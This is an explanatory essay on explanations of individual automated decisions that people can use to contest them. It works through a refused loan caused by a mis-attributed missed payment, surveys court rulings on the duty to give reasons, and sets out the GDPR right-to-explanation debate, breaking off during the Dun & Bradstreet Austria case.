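# Explanations of individual AI decisions that people can use to challenge them

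## What an explanation of one decision is for

Banks, employers, schools and public authorities use AI systems to make or support decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a loan, a job interview, a visa or a benefit. A per-decision explanation is an account of why such a system produced a particular output in one case. In its guidance *What goes into an explanation?*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes "outcome-based" explanations, which concern the result in one case, from "process-based" ones, which concern how an organisation designed and runs the system. To contest a decision is to argue that it was wrong and that the organisation should reverse it. Someone who wants to do this needs an account of their own case, because a description of the whole system is the same for every applicant.

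### One refused loan

Take a lender that decides on consumer loans with a small model. A model, in this sense, is a rule that turns facts about a person into a number, and developers usually fit the rule to the records of past borrowers. This one has three inputs (the technical literature also calls them features): yearly income in thousands of euros, the debt ratio, which is the share of income that goes to paying debts, and the number of missed payments on file. The model combines them into a score, z:

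z = 0.2 + 0.04 × income − 3 × debt ratio − 0.8 × missed payments

The multipliers are the weights. A second formula converts the score into an estimated probability, p, that the applicant will repay:

p = 1/(1 + e^−z)

A score of zero gives a probability, p, of 0.50, and higher scores move p towards 1. The lender approves the loan if p is above 0.60. This threshold reflects the lender's choice about how much risk of default to accept, not a fact about the applicant.

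The applicant earns 50,000 euros, has a debt ratio of 0.40 and has one missed payment on file. Her score is 0.2 + 2.0 − 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.2, which gives p = 0.55, and the lender refuses her. But the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name. Without it, her score is 1.0 and p is 0.73, well above the approval threshold, and the lender would have approved the loan.

This model is a logistic regression. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, counts it among the "interpretable" models, whose formulas a trained person can read directly. The formula is open and the arithmetic is right, but the refusal is still wrong because of a single entry in the input.

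Whether a decision is wrong depends on the standard used to judge it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish the actual decision, which comes from the model's estimate and the values the decision maker has on file, from the decision that the person's true values would warrant at the decision maker's own threshold. Both can differ from the decision that would match what the person later does, and nobody knows at the time of the application whether she will repay. The applicant does not have to prove that she will, because if the model's estimates are sound, her true values put her at 0.73, above the lender's own threshold of 0.60.

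Credit bureaus, which keep files on people's borrowing and sell them to lenders, are familiar with this sort of mistake. Experian, one of the three big US bureaus, describes a "mixed file" in *Inaccuracies in Reporting* as the unintentional combination of two or more people's files, and gives common names as one cause. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), a US advocacy group, cites a Federal Trade Commission study in which one in five consumers had a verified error in their credit report and one in 20 had a serious one. Those figures cover all errors, not just mixed files. The news organisation ProPublica reported on a Colorado accountant whose score fell by roughly 85 points over a $240,000 student loan that her ex-husband owed. The loan's account manager confirmed that she was not responsible. When she complained through the federal consumer regulator, all three bureaus replied that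 they had verified the debt as hers, and none addressed her documents.

### Who uses the explanation

The applicant is the obvious reader of an explanation, and she needs to see the values the lender used, in words she can check against her own life. If the explanation lists "missed payments: 1" with a date and the creditor's name, she can spot the error without any statistics, because she knows she never had an account there. The ICO similarly says that people who know which data went into a decision, through what it calls a data explanation, can object that some of it was incorrect or irrelevant, or that something relevant was missing.

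The lender's reviewer, an employee who can confirm or override the refusal, knows the system but not the applicant. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, lists what such a person needs in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026): plain-language summaries of the system's logic or of the reasoning for each decision under review, a measure of how confident the system is, realistic time, and explicit authority to override. On this loan he would also need the source of the missed-payment entry, including the date of birth attached to it, because he can't tell from the 0.55 alone whether it rests on someone else's debt.

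An appeal body, such as an ombudsman, cannot rely on what the lender chooses to show it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that providers must not be able to withhold the record from reviewers, that reviews need defined timelines, and that remedies must follow from the reasons given. For the loan, the record means the stored inputs, the model version, the threshold in force that day and what staff did with the result.

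A court will want all of that and will also ask what entitled the lender to decide as it did. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. A reason, in this sense, is a consideration offered to justify the decision under a rule or standard that applies to it. "The model subtracted 0.8 for a missed payment" does not become a reason until someone shows that the lender may count missed payments and that this one is the borrower's. The same work also warns that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that nobody recorded. EU courts will soon face the question in consumer credit. Górski treats Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which entitles borrowers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of an automated credit assessment, as the central provision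 for credit scoring. Member states must apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026, according to the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2023).

A single explanation is unlikely to suit all four readers. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, Bank for International Settlements, 2025) cites guidance from insurance supervisors that auditors and supervisors need fuller technical information than policyholders. Separate versions are fine as long as they all describe the same decision and are based on the same stored inputs.

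### Justifying the model, recourse and contesting

The purpose of an explanation determines which facts belong in it, so it matters more than differences in how much detail readers can use. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish three purposes: justifying the use of a model, recourse, and contesting a past decision.

Justification, as they use the word, concerns the model as a whole and everyone it might assess. Is it reliable, is it fair, may this institution use it? The evidence is the model's track record, experts produce that evidence, and the burden of proof lies with the developers and the organisation that uses the model. Suppose the lender can show that among applicants with an estimated probability near 0.55, about 55 in 100 do repay. That is good evidence for using the model. The applicant can accept all of it and still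 have a perfect case, since she was never a 0.55 applicant. (Górski and *Record Sufficiency* use "justification" differently, for the reasons behind a single decision. The plain word "reason" avoids the muddle.)

Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time. Huang and Grote call it forward-looking and cooperative: the person takes it for granted that the past decision was unproblematic and asks what to do now. The usual tool is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of a small change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Here the lender could write, "If you earned 5,200 euros more, we would have approved your loan." That is true. At an income of 55.2 the score rises to about 0.41 and p comes out just above 0.60. It is even a little pessimistic, because a higher income with the same debts also lowers her debt ratio, and then about 3,300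 euros would do. (Huang and Grote note that counterfactuals often ignore such links between inputs.)

The advice is also bad for this applicant. She would look for better-paid work while her namesake's missed payment stayed in her file and lowered every later score by 0.8. Under the model's weights, she would have to earn another 20,000 euros a year to offset that. The lender's sentence is true, but it gives her no reason to suspect an error.

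A person contests a decision after it has been made. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They also count milder demands, such as a review or a rerun. The relationship is adversarial, because the person presumes a mistake and has to find it, while the institution may prefer that she doesn't. An error can reduce trust in the institution or expose it to liability. Huang and Grote ask only for evidence strong enough to trigger a review, which is less than overturning the decision requires.

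The sentence that would help her contest the refusal is, "Without the recorded missed payment, we would have approved your loan." It has the same form as the advice about income, comes from the same model and is just as true. Many counterfactuals hold for any one refusal, so it matters a great deal who chooses which one she sees. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a woman called Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual about that ratio would alert her to the error, because she can calculate her own ratio and see that it is already low enough. But input errors are more or less random, and no procedure for choosing counterfactuals can guarantee that she gets that one. Huang and Grote propose a much simpler remedy, which is to ask people to confirm that their records are correct and up to date. This seems plainly right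 for the refused loan, and the lender need only add a few lines to a letter. It would not help an applicant whose data are all accurate and who objects to how the model weights them.

Freiesleben and colleagues draw a similar contrast between recourse, which assumes that the decision is valid, and contesting, which presumes that it may not be. The ICO's guidance treats the two as more compatible. It lists "challenging a decision" and "changing behaviour" as purposes of the same explanation of the system's rationale, on the idea that people will challenge reasoning they find flawed and adapt to reasoning they find sound. That can work, but only if the explanation gives a person the information she needs to tell whether the reasoning is sound, and the advice to earn more doesn't provide it.

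The use of these terms varies. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, use "recourse" to mean disputing an outcome, which is nearly the opposite of the sense above, and extend "contestability" to include influence over a system's future decisions. They agree that an explanation provides a basis for a challenge but doesn't replace a way to bring one.

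### Faithfulness, intelligibility and timeliness

Even an explanation that the lender writes with a challenge in mind can mislead the applicant if it is not faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output. Suppose the lender's letter gives "short time with current employer" as the ground for refusal. Length of employment is not among the model's three inputs, so it cannot have affected the score. The applicant could prove that she has spent ten years in the same job and still not get the loan. The lender may have given this explanation in good faith, since Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that the available techniques for explaining complex models can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading.

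Intelligibility is how well the intended reader can understand and use an explanation. The lender might send her the formula, the weights and the result, z = 0.2, with the missed payment labelled by the name of its database column. That explanation could hardly be more faithful, but she may well be unable to use it. Górski complains of this practice of giving consumers formulas and weights without explaining how they relate to their own situation. Even legal experts who work on AI can struggle with computed explanations. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed such experts several types of explanation for a credit decision, collected nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews. The group was small, but the experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information.

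The lender must settle its explanation early enough for others to trust it and deliver it early enough for the applicant to use it. Suppose the lender accepts requests for review within 30 days of a refusal and sends its letter on day 45. The letter names the missed payment, the date and the creditor, so the applicant sees the mistake at once, but the lender no longer has to review the decision. An explanation first written after a complaint is harder to trust because the lender already knows what it will have to defend.

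### Contesting the reviewer

Suppose she does write in time, and a human reviewer at the lender reviews the case and confirms the refusal. His approval is also a decision, and it may lack reasons of its own. Perhaps he saw that 0.55 was below 0.60 and signed. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EDPS argues that when an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process becomes in effect automated. Besides the error in her file, the applicant can then complain that nobody examined the entry she disputed.

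The reviewer can also make a mistake when the model has not. Suppose the lender corrects the file and p rises to 0.73, but he still refuses her. Even a flawless explanation of the score would not tell her why, so she needs his reasons. Huang and Grote analyse only fully automated decisions, but they acknowledge that people can use good predictions in objectionable ways and can use their discretion to make up for bad ones. The ICO expects organisations to tell people how and why a human reached a judgement with the help of an AI output.

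That requires a record of what the human did. Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should record and analyse every override of the system and have clear evidence that all decisions can be traced to their grounds. The second measure matters more for this applicant, because the reviewer who signed her refusal overrode nothing and so would not appear in a log of overrides.

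## What courts require of reasons

If the applicant challenges her refusal in court, the judges will apply tests much older than credit scoring. Courts have spent decades ruling on whether ministers, tribunals and other judges explained their decisions well enough, and people made almost all of those decisions. These rulings show what an explanation must contain for a court to make much use of it.

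### Why the law asks for reasons

Most judges explain the duty to give reasons by starting with the person who lost. Hill (2026) collects the main English authorities in *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*. In one of them, *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, the Court of Appeal observed that a losing party who gets no reasons cannot know whether the judge went wrong, and so whether she has grounds for an appeal. In *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002), still the leading case, the court said more simply that there is no justice if the parties cannot see why one of them won and the other lost.

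Appeal courts also need reasons to do their own work. In England a party usually needs permission to appeal, which a judge decides in a short procedure. If the lower court's judgment is unclear, that judge may have to let the appeal go ahead just to find out whether the judgment was flawed.

Having to give reasons is also supposed to improve the decision itself. The judges in *Flannery* thought that it "concentrates the mind". The Supreme Court of Canada, in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), likewise expects drafting reasons to make officials examine their own thinking more carefully. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) cites research that having to explain a decision can affect people's choices for better or worse, and notes that people are notoriously inaccurate about their own reasons afterwards. Any benefit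 also depends on somebody working out the reasons before the decision is made. It doesn't arise when software drafts a letter after a model has produced its score. The lender's staff can still benefit earlier, when they choose the inputs and the threshold and have to defend those choices to each other.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer pointed out in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is more general than the decision it supports. A lender that tells someone "we refused you because you missed a payment" has taken a position on everyone who misses a payment, and should treat them the same way unless it can point to a difference. A lender that says only "refused" makes no such commitment. Schauer thought this helps explain why judges and officials so often give no reasons. They may be confident about the case in front of them but much less sure about the others their reason would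 cover.

Suppose the lender tells our applicant that it refused her because of a missed payment. Another applicant has the same income and one missed payment, but a debt ratio of only 0.20. His score is 0.8, which gives p = 0.69, and the lender approves him. So a missed payment alone isn't enough for a refusal, and the reason the lender gave her was incomplete. Its full rule is the scoring formula together with the approval threshold. Once the lender states that rule, she can argue that the rule is a bad one or, more usefully here, that the missed payment isn't hers.

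### The grounds given at the time

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court refused to uphold an agency's order on grounds the agency had not given. The Securities and Exchange Commission was reviewing the reorganisation of a utility holding company whose managers had bought preferred shares while the plans were pending. It refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other holders, relying on what it took to be settled, court-made rules about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that the courts had not settled any such rules. The Commission's own experience of reorganisations might have supported the order, but the Commission had not relied on it. The Commission then reconsidered, reached the same result based on its reading of the statute and its own experience, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947.

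The rule stops an agency's lawyers, or a court trying to help the agency, from choosing the grounds for a decision in place of the officials who have the power to make it. It can't stop those officials from knowing all along which result they want, as the Commission may have done. The rule can also look like a formality, because the managers gained only four years from it.

Canadian law takes a similar approach. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to two Russian spies living under false names. The registrar of citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate because Canada withholds citizenship by birth from the children of diplomats and of other "representatives or employees" of a foreign government. The Supreme Court held that the decision was unreasonable because the registrar had not addressed strong indications, in the statute and in international law, that the exception applies only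 when the parents have diplomatic privileges and immunities.

The Court explained that a decider who owes reasons must actually justify the outcome to the people it affects, even if someone else could justify it. An otherwise reasonable result cannot stand if the decider reached it on an improper basis, and a reviewing court should not ordinarily supply better reasons. An authority also may not send someone inadequate reasons and then defend the decision with internal records that the person never saw. So if a benefits agency runs a scoring model, even a complete log on its own servers will not make up for a letter that doesn't explain the decision.

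Courts read the reasons together with the evidence, the parties' submissions and any published policies, and they may "connect the dots" where the direction of the reasoning is clear. The person challenging the decision bears the burden of proof, and a minor misstep is not enough to overturn it.

The Federal Court of Appeal applied *Vavilov* in *Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* (2026). The environment minister had given the company a permit to build a disposal site for low-level radioactive waste at Chalk River. Persaud's *Federal Court of Appeal Ruling Dismisses the Appeal of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* reports that the work involved rock blasting and clearing grassland and forest, and that the permit included measures to protect one turtle species and two bat species. The Species at Risk Act required the minister to form the opinion that "all reasonable alternatives" had been considered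 and the "best solution" adopted. The minister did not have to give formal reasons and gave none, so the judges looked in the permit, a public letter, a decision memorandum and a science review. They found no explanation of what either phrase meant or which other sites counted as reasonable alternatives.

The court would not rely on an affidavit that a civil servant later swore in support of the decision. *Back to 'Reasons First'* (McCarthy Tétrault, 2026) quotes the judges' concern about "bootstrapping", in which an authority presents the court with what are essentially new reasons. The lower court had also found against the minister, but the appeal judges disapproved of it working out for itself what the statute required. They accepted that the site might be a defensible choice but still sent the matter back, because "it is not the court's job to craft coherent reasons for administrative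 decisions".

English courts are a little more flexible about reasons given after a decision, according to *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court. An official who had to give reasons at the time of the decision ordinarily can't add to or change them later, particularly if no record from that time supports the new version. But where an official gave none, courts have sometimes considered reasons in later letters, and they have declined to grant a remedy when adequate reasons arrived before the case came to court. Sales suggests that courts should in principle be more open to later reasons for automated decisions, since having to produce reasons immediately might slow the system down.

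That argument seems weak. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that developers can design AI systems to store their inputs, intermediate steps and outputs exactly, and Sales himself lists a good audit trail as a possible benefit of automation. The deployer (the organisation using the system) can keep that record without slowing it down and write the letter from the record a week later. If it kept no record, its later reasons deserve the usual suspicion. Sales wants courts to examine such reasons carefully, especially when the responsible official can't personally explain why the system reached its result.

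The EU's Court of Justice is stricter about when reasons must be given. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), where the European Parliament had excluded a candidate from a recruitment competition, the Court held that an institution must in principle send its reasons with the decision. The institution can't make up for missing reasons by explaining itself once the case is in court.

### A link between the facts and the outcome

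Reasons given on time can still fail to support a decision. In 1981 the US road safety agency revoked a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that the rule might save few lives because manufacturers planned to fit nearly all cars with automatic belts that owners could detach. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The agency could have required airbags instead, and it had not explained why it didn't. It had also been too quick to assume that people would detach the belts, since a belt that fastens itself stays on until someone undoes it. The Court held that an agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made".

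*State Farm* concerned a general rule, but American courts review agencies' individual decisions under the same standard. The standard is well suited to scoring models because a letter about a score often gives a fact and an outcome without explaining how they are connected. "You have one missed payment" and "we refuse the loan" may both be accurate, but the lender's threshold and the weight it gives to missed payments connect the two. An applicant who doesn't know either can't tell whether the missed payment mattered.

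The connection can also rest on something that doesn't exist. The Federal Court decided *Horvath v. Canada* on 3 November 2026. The case involved a man from Hungary who had received refugee protection in Canada in 2016. The Canadian authorities later learned that Hungary had prosecuted him for harassing a former partner. He said he hadn't known about the case and that the Hungarian police force he used to work for had invented it. In 2024 the Refugee Protection Division, a tribunal, took away his status. The law excludes people from refugee protection if they committed a "serious non-political crime" before coming to Canada, so the outcome depended on whether harassment was serious enough.

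*Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that the tribunal answered with a quotation in which the Federal Court supposedly declared that Canadian judges had always treated criminal harassment as serious enough to count. The tribunal gave no citation, and Justice Angus Grant found that the quotation did not appear in any of the court's rulings. *Jurisprudence fantôme à la SPR* (Fleury, 2026) adds that the minister's lawyer had also noticed the problem and attributed it to a typo, which the judge did not accept. Grant would have excused a missing citation to a real case, and he would not have worried much about an accurate paraphrase without one. But this was a direct quotation from what looked like a "phantom" judgment, and it settled the question the tribunal had to decide. He could not tell where it came from or, more importantly, what part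 it had played in the tribunal's reasoning.

Nobody in the case argued that the tribunal had used AI. Horvath's lawyer told Mach that he suspected carelessness rather than AI, and the Immigration and Refugee Board says it directs its members not to use AI tools when they write decisions. The ruling is still useful for AI-assisted decisions because the judge only needed to see that he couldn't follow the reasoning where it mattered most, whoever or whatever had produced the quotation. It is less certain how widely the ruling applies, because Grant also found other errors, including that the tribunal had ignored the actual sentence of 180 hours of community work, and Fleury reports that Grant weighed all the errors together. One invented citation on a side issue might well not be enough to overturn a decision.

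A decision-maker who relies on a precedent must explain why it applies to the case. According to Mondaq's *Don't just do it—justify it*, the decision under review in *Pepa v. Canada* was unreasonable partly because the decision-maker had not done this.

### How much detail is enough

Length is a poor guide to whether reasons are adequate. In *Flannery*, the two sides' experts flatly contradicted each other, and the 29-page judgment did not explain why the judge preferred the defendants' experts. The Court of Appeal set the judgment aside and ordered a new trial. A ten-page printout of model inputs might likewise fail to explain why a decision was made.

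*Flannery* then led to what the judges in *English* called a "cottage industry" of appeals over inadequate reasons, which they tried to limit. As Hill explains, they held that a judge need not deal with every argument or explain every factor that influenced him, but must identify the issues that were vital to his conclusion and explain how he resolved them. If the case depended on which witness to believe, it may be enough to write that one of them clearly remembered the events better. A party should not appeal over poor reasons unless, even knowing the evidence and the arguments, she can't understand why she lost.

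English appeal courts will also search the underlying material for reasons that support an unclear decision. This is more generous to the decision-maker than *Canadian Nuclear Laboratories*, but the gap may be smaller than it appears, because both countries let a court infer reasons that the decision-maker evidently had. They differ over how hard the court should look for them.

The European Court of Human Rights reads a duty to give reasons into Article 6 of the European Convention, the right to a fair trial. It too accepts that courts need not answer every argument in detail, but it has found violations where a judgment left it unclear whether the court had considered a point fundamental to the case. In *Helle v Finland* (1997), it held that a court that gives sparse reasons must still have addressed the essential issues itself, and must not "merely endorse without further ado" a lower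 court's findings. Article 6 does not apply to the lender's reviewer, who is not a court, but he made much the same mistake when he saw that 0.55 was below 0.60 and signed.

*South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004), the English planning case that lawyers cite most often on reasons, shows how short adequate reasons can be. Linda Porter, a Romany woman of 62, had lived since 1985 without planning permission in a mobile home on land she owned in the Green Belt, where planning policy forbids most building. An inspector dismissed her appeal in 1998, but another allowed a new appeal in 2002. When the council challenged the permission, the Court of Appeal itself raised the issue of the inspector's reasons. It held that they were inadequate and that a list of hardships was not enough. The House of Lords restored her permission.

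The inspector gave his reasons in only a few paragraphs. He asked whether "very special circumstances" justified an exception to the policy, and he found them in three facts taken together: Porter's status as a Gypsy, her chronic ill-health, and the lack of anywhere else for her to go. He also explained that he departed from the 1998 decision because some council sites had been free then but none were now, and because her health had become much worse. Anyone who disagreed with him could see from these reasons what to dispute.

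Estates Gazette's *PP 2010/136* (2010) quotes Lord Brown's summary of the law in that case, which says that reasons must be "intelligible" and "adequate". They must let the reader understand why the decider reached the result and what he concluded on the "principal important controversial issues". The challenger must also show that the poor reasons substantially prejudiced her. The House of Lords adopted examples of such prejudice from an earlier case, including a refusal so obscure that it raises real doubt whether the decider acted lawfully, and one that leaves a developer unable to judge whether a different application would succeed. In planning law, then, the same set of reasons is meant to help people both contest a decision and do better next time. In the case of the refused loan, those two purposes need different facts.

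Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides that "legal acts shall state the reasons on which they are based". The Court of Justice explained in *Commission v Sytraval* (1998) that the statement of reasons must show the institution's reasoning clearly and unequivocally, so that the people concerned can learn why it acted and the court can review what it did. The statement need not cover every relevant fact and point of law. How much it must cover depends on the context and on what the recipient already knows.

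### Who owes reasons

These duties leave large gaps. In the United Kingdom, Sales notes, public bodies have no general duty to give reasons. A statute may impose one, the courts usually imply one where a decision resembles a judge's, and sometimes fairness requires one. In *Doody*, the House of Lords required the Home Secretary, when setting minimum terms for prisoners serving life sentences, to show "how his mind is working". A British official making a less serious decision, under a statute that doesn't mention reasons, may lawfully give none. *Case Law in Brief* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada's public summary of *Vavilov*, confirms that some Canadian decision-makers don't have to give reasons either, but stresses that it is usually important for them to do so. A decision-maker with no duty to give reasons may still need a record from which a court can follow the reasoning, as *Canadian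 Nuclear Laboratories* shows.

These duties to give reasons bind public bodies, not private organisations. *Chenery* and *State Farm* bind US federal agencies, *Vavilov* governs the review of Canadian administrative decisions, and *Porter* applied a rule for planning inspectors. The duties in *English* and under Article 6 fall on courts and tribunals. Article 296 binds the EU's own institutions, but in *Heylens* (1987) the Court of Justice extended a similar duty to national authorities that refuse a right under EU law. French authorities in that case had refused to recognise a Belgian football trainer's diploma without telling him why. A bank's duty to explain a refused loan has to come from a statute or a contract, and in Europe the law on data protection and consumer credit imposes such a duty.

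The cases are still worth applying to the bank. Legislators who require a "clear" or "meaningful" explanation seldom define the word, so a judge interpreting it will probably look at what courts already expect of public authorities. Courts don't have to adopt the whole standard, though, and a lender could reasonably argue that a decision about a consumer loan requires less explanation than a decision to take away someone's refugee status.

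### A checklist applied to a one-line refusal

Despite their differences, the cases agree on a good deal. A reason that will survive a challenge has these properties:

- It is specific to the case. It names the facts about this person that made the difference.
- It responds to the main arguments that she put forward, though not to all of them.
- It ties the facts to a rule that the decider has the authority to apply, and is willing to apply to other people.
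- It dates from the time of the decision, or draws on a record that does.
- It is sufficient for review, so that an outsider can follow the steps from the facts to the outcome and check each of them.

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant on the day of the refusal, "Your application did not meet our lending criteria." The sentence is true and prompt, but it meets none of the other requirements so far that can apply to it. It would fit every refused applicant equally well. It mentions criteria without stating any, so it commits the lender to nothing. An ombudsman who read it could not tell whether the lender had looked at the applicant's file. It also harms her in the way that matters in *Porter*, because it leaves out the fact she would have disputed.

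The lender can do much better in three sentences: "We lend when our model puts the chance of repayment above 60%, and it put yours at 55%. It used your income of €50,000, your debt ratio of 40% and one missed payment, which a creditor reported to the credit bureau. Without the missed payment, the figure would have been 73%." The letter should add the creditor's name and the date. These numbers all existed when the lender decided, so nobody has to reconstruct them. The applicant can spot the false entry, and an ombudsman can repeat the calculation.

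The checklist's requirement to respond to her arguments applies once she replies to that letter, saying that the missed payment belongs to somebody else. A reviewer who answers that the model "correctly applied our criteria" has repeated the original reason and ignored her point. An adequate answer would address it: "We compared the date of birth on the creditor's record with yours. They differ, so we have removed the entry and approved the loan." If the reviewer confirms the refusal, he has to explain why he thinks the entry is hers.

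An applicant should raise her objections early. McCarthy Tétrault's *Speak now or forever lose the point* describes a 2026 Canadian environmental case in which the Federal Court of Appeal held that raising concerns late could count against people who later challenged the decision as unreasonable. That is fair only if the decider has told them enough to know what to raise. An applicant can hardly be blamed for not disputing a missed payment sooner if the one-line letter she received didn't mention it.

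### What reasons cost

There is a reasonable case against requiring all this. Giving reasons takes time. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of a doctor who might make fewer mistakes if she explained every diagnosis to a colleague, but would also see fewer patients. They conclude that society demands an explanation mainly when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing about an error would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one. Decision-makers who must write thousands of letters also turn to stock phrases, which are easy to write but explain little.

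American juries make some of the gravest legal decisions, yet nobody can compel them to explain why they believed one witness and not another. Doshi-Velez and colleagues report two justifications for this. Jurors who had to explain themselves in public might prefer popular verdicts to correct ones, and if parties could challenge the jurors' reasoning, trials would take longer and the public might trust them less. It may seem odd to require even a short explanation for a loan decision when a jury can convict someone of murder without giving one.

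The protection that lets juries withhold their reasons does not extend easily to AI systems. A model is not exposed to pressure from the public gallery, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues conclude that the law does not need to shield AI systems as it shields jurors. A lender's staff, however, may be under considerable pressure to write reasons that are easy to defend. Juries also work within a procedure that partly compensates for the lack of reasons, with open evidence, argument from both sides and directions from a judge. The European Court of Human Rights relied on such safeguards in *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010) when it accepted that a jury may convict without giving reasons. It still found a violation, because the questions put to the jury were too vague for the defendant to understand why it had convicted him. A loan applicant usually has none of these safeguards and may see only the lender's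 letter.

The objection about cost is stronger for some decisions than for others. An inspector who weighs someone's illness against planning policy has to write his reasons by hand, and courts have responded by letting him be brief. A lender that uses a scoring model already has the inputs, the threshold and the result, and software can put them into a letter for very little money. But Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that developers must plan for explanations from the start, which may burden small companies, and that requiring explanations can rule out a more accurate system whose workings nobody can reduce to a few factors. Having a person examine a disputed entry is more expensive, but only the applicants who object will need that.

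Boilerplate used to be easy to recognise because everyone received the same sentence. Software can now write each applicant a different letter that cites her own income and missed payment, even if no employee has opened her file. These details are still useful because she can check them, but they are not evidence that anyone considered her case. A court that has to decide whether someone did will need to look at the record of how the decision was made.

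## The right to an explanation in European law

A private lender in the EU must give a refused applicant an explanation mainly because it used data about her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights against any "controller", meaning an organisation that decides why and how to process their personal data. Four of its articles and one paragraph of its preamble deal with automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years over whether these provisions give people a right to an explanation of an individual decision, and the Court of Justice did not answer the question until 2025.

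### What the GDPR provides

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on the contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, but the article does not mention an explanation. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

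Article 13 lists what a controller must tell people when it collects data from them, and Article 14 does the same for data that come from elsewhere, such as a credit bureau. Article 15 lets people ask for a copy of their data and for further details. For automated decisions, all three articles require the controller to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing.

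Only Recital 71 explicitly mentions a right to an explanation of the decision. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs of an EU law's preamble. They help judges interpret the law but are not binding on their own.

### The dispute of 2017

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi set out the sceptical view in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining one decision, and found that the regulation requires only the first. They noted that the European Parliament had wanted a right to an explanation in the binding text, but the final compromise left it in the recital. They also pointed out that Articles 13 and 14 apply when a controller obtains the data, before it has decided anything, so at that stage it can only describe the system. Article 15 uses the same wording, which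 they argued should have the same meaning there. They considered the gap a flaw and suggested how legislators could fix it.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), where they argued that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, above all to exercise her other rights, such as the right to contest. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation can be separated so neatly, because someone who understands a model's logic and knows her own inputs can often work out her own result. With the lender's formula, for example, the applicant who was refused a loan can calculate her 0.55 from her income, her debt ratio and the missed payment. If the lender tells her only that it "considers income, debts and payment history", it has still described its system, but she can't use that description to calculate her result.

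Gianclaudio Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé likewise found a right to an explanation in the GDPR. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale worried instead that explanations might not help people much even if the law required them.

Wachter and colleagues seem right about the drafting history, but their reading of Article 15 is less convincing, because a person can use that article after a refusal, when the controller has an actual decision to describe.

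### Who makes the decision

Before deciding what an explanation must contain, the Court of Justice had to decide who owes one when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, gave a lender a score for a woman who was then refused a loan. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. It told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it had made no decision because it only supplied the score to the lender.

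In December 2023 (case C-634/21) the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The duty to explain therefore fell on the credit bureau that calculated the score. If the Court had treated only the lender as making a decision, the applicant could not have got a proper explanation, because the lender did not know how the score was calculated and the bureau would have had no duty to explain it.

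The ruling is also relevant to a lender that runs its own model and has an employee sign the refusals. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, a commentary on a later case about expert evidence, concludes from SCHUFA that a human signature proves very little if the person signing relied heavily on the software. If an employee signs a refusal because the applicant's score of 0.55 is below the 0.60 cutoff, Article 22 probably still covers it.

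### The ten-euro phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerns a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The phone company refused to enter into or extend the contract with a customer known as CK because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her, by automated assessment, as not creditworthy enough.

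CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold anything beyond what it had already told her, which was a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough. The ruling became final, but D&B disclosed nothing further. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had met its obligation, and CK sued again.

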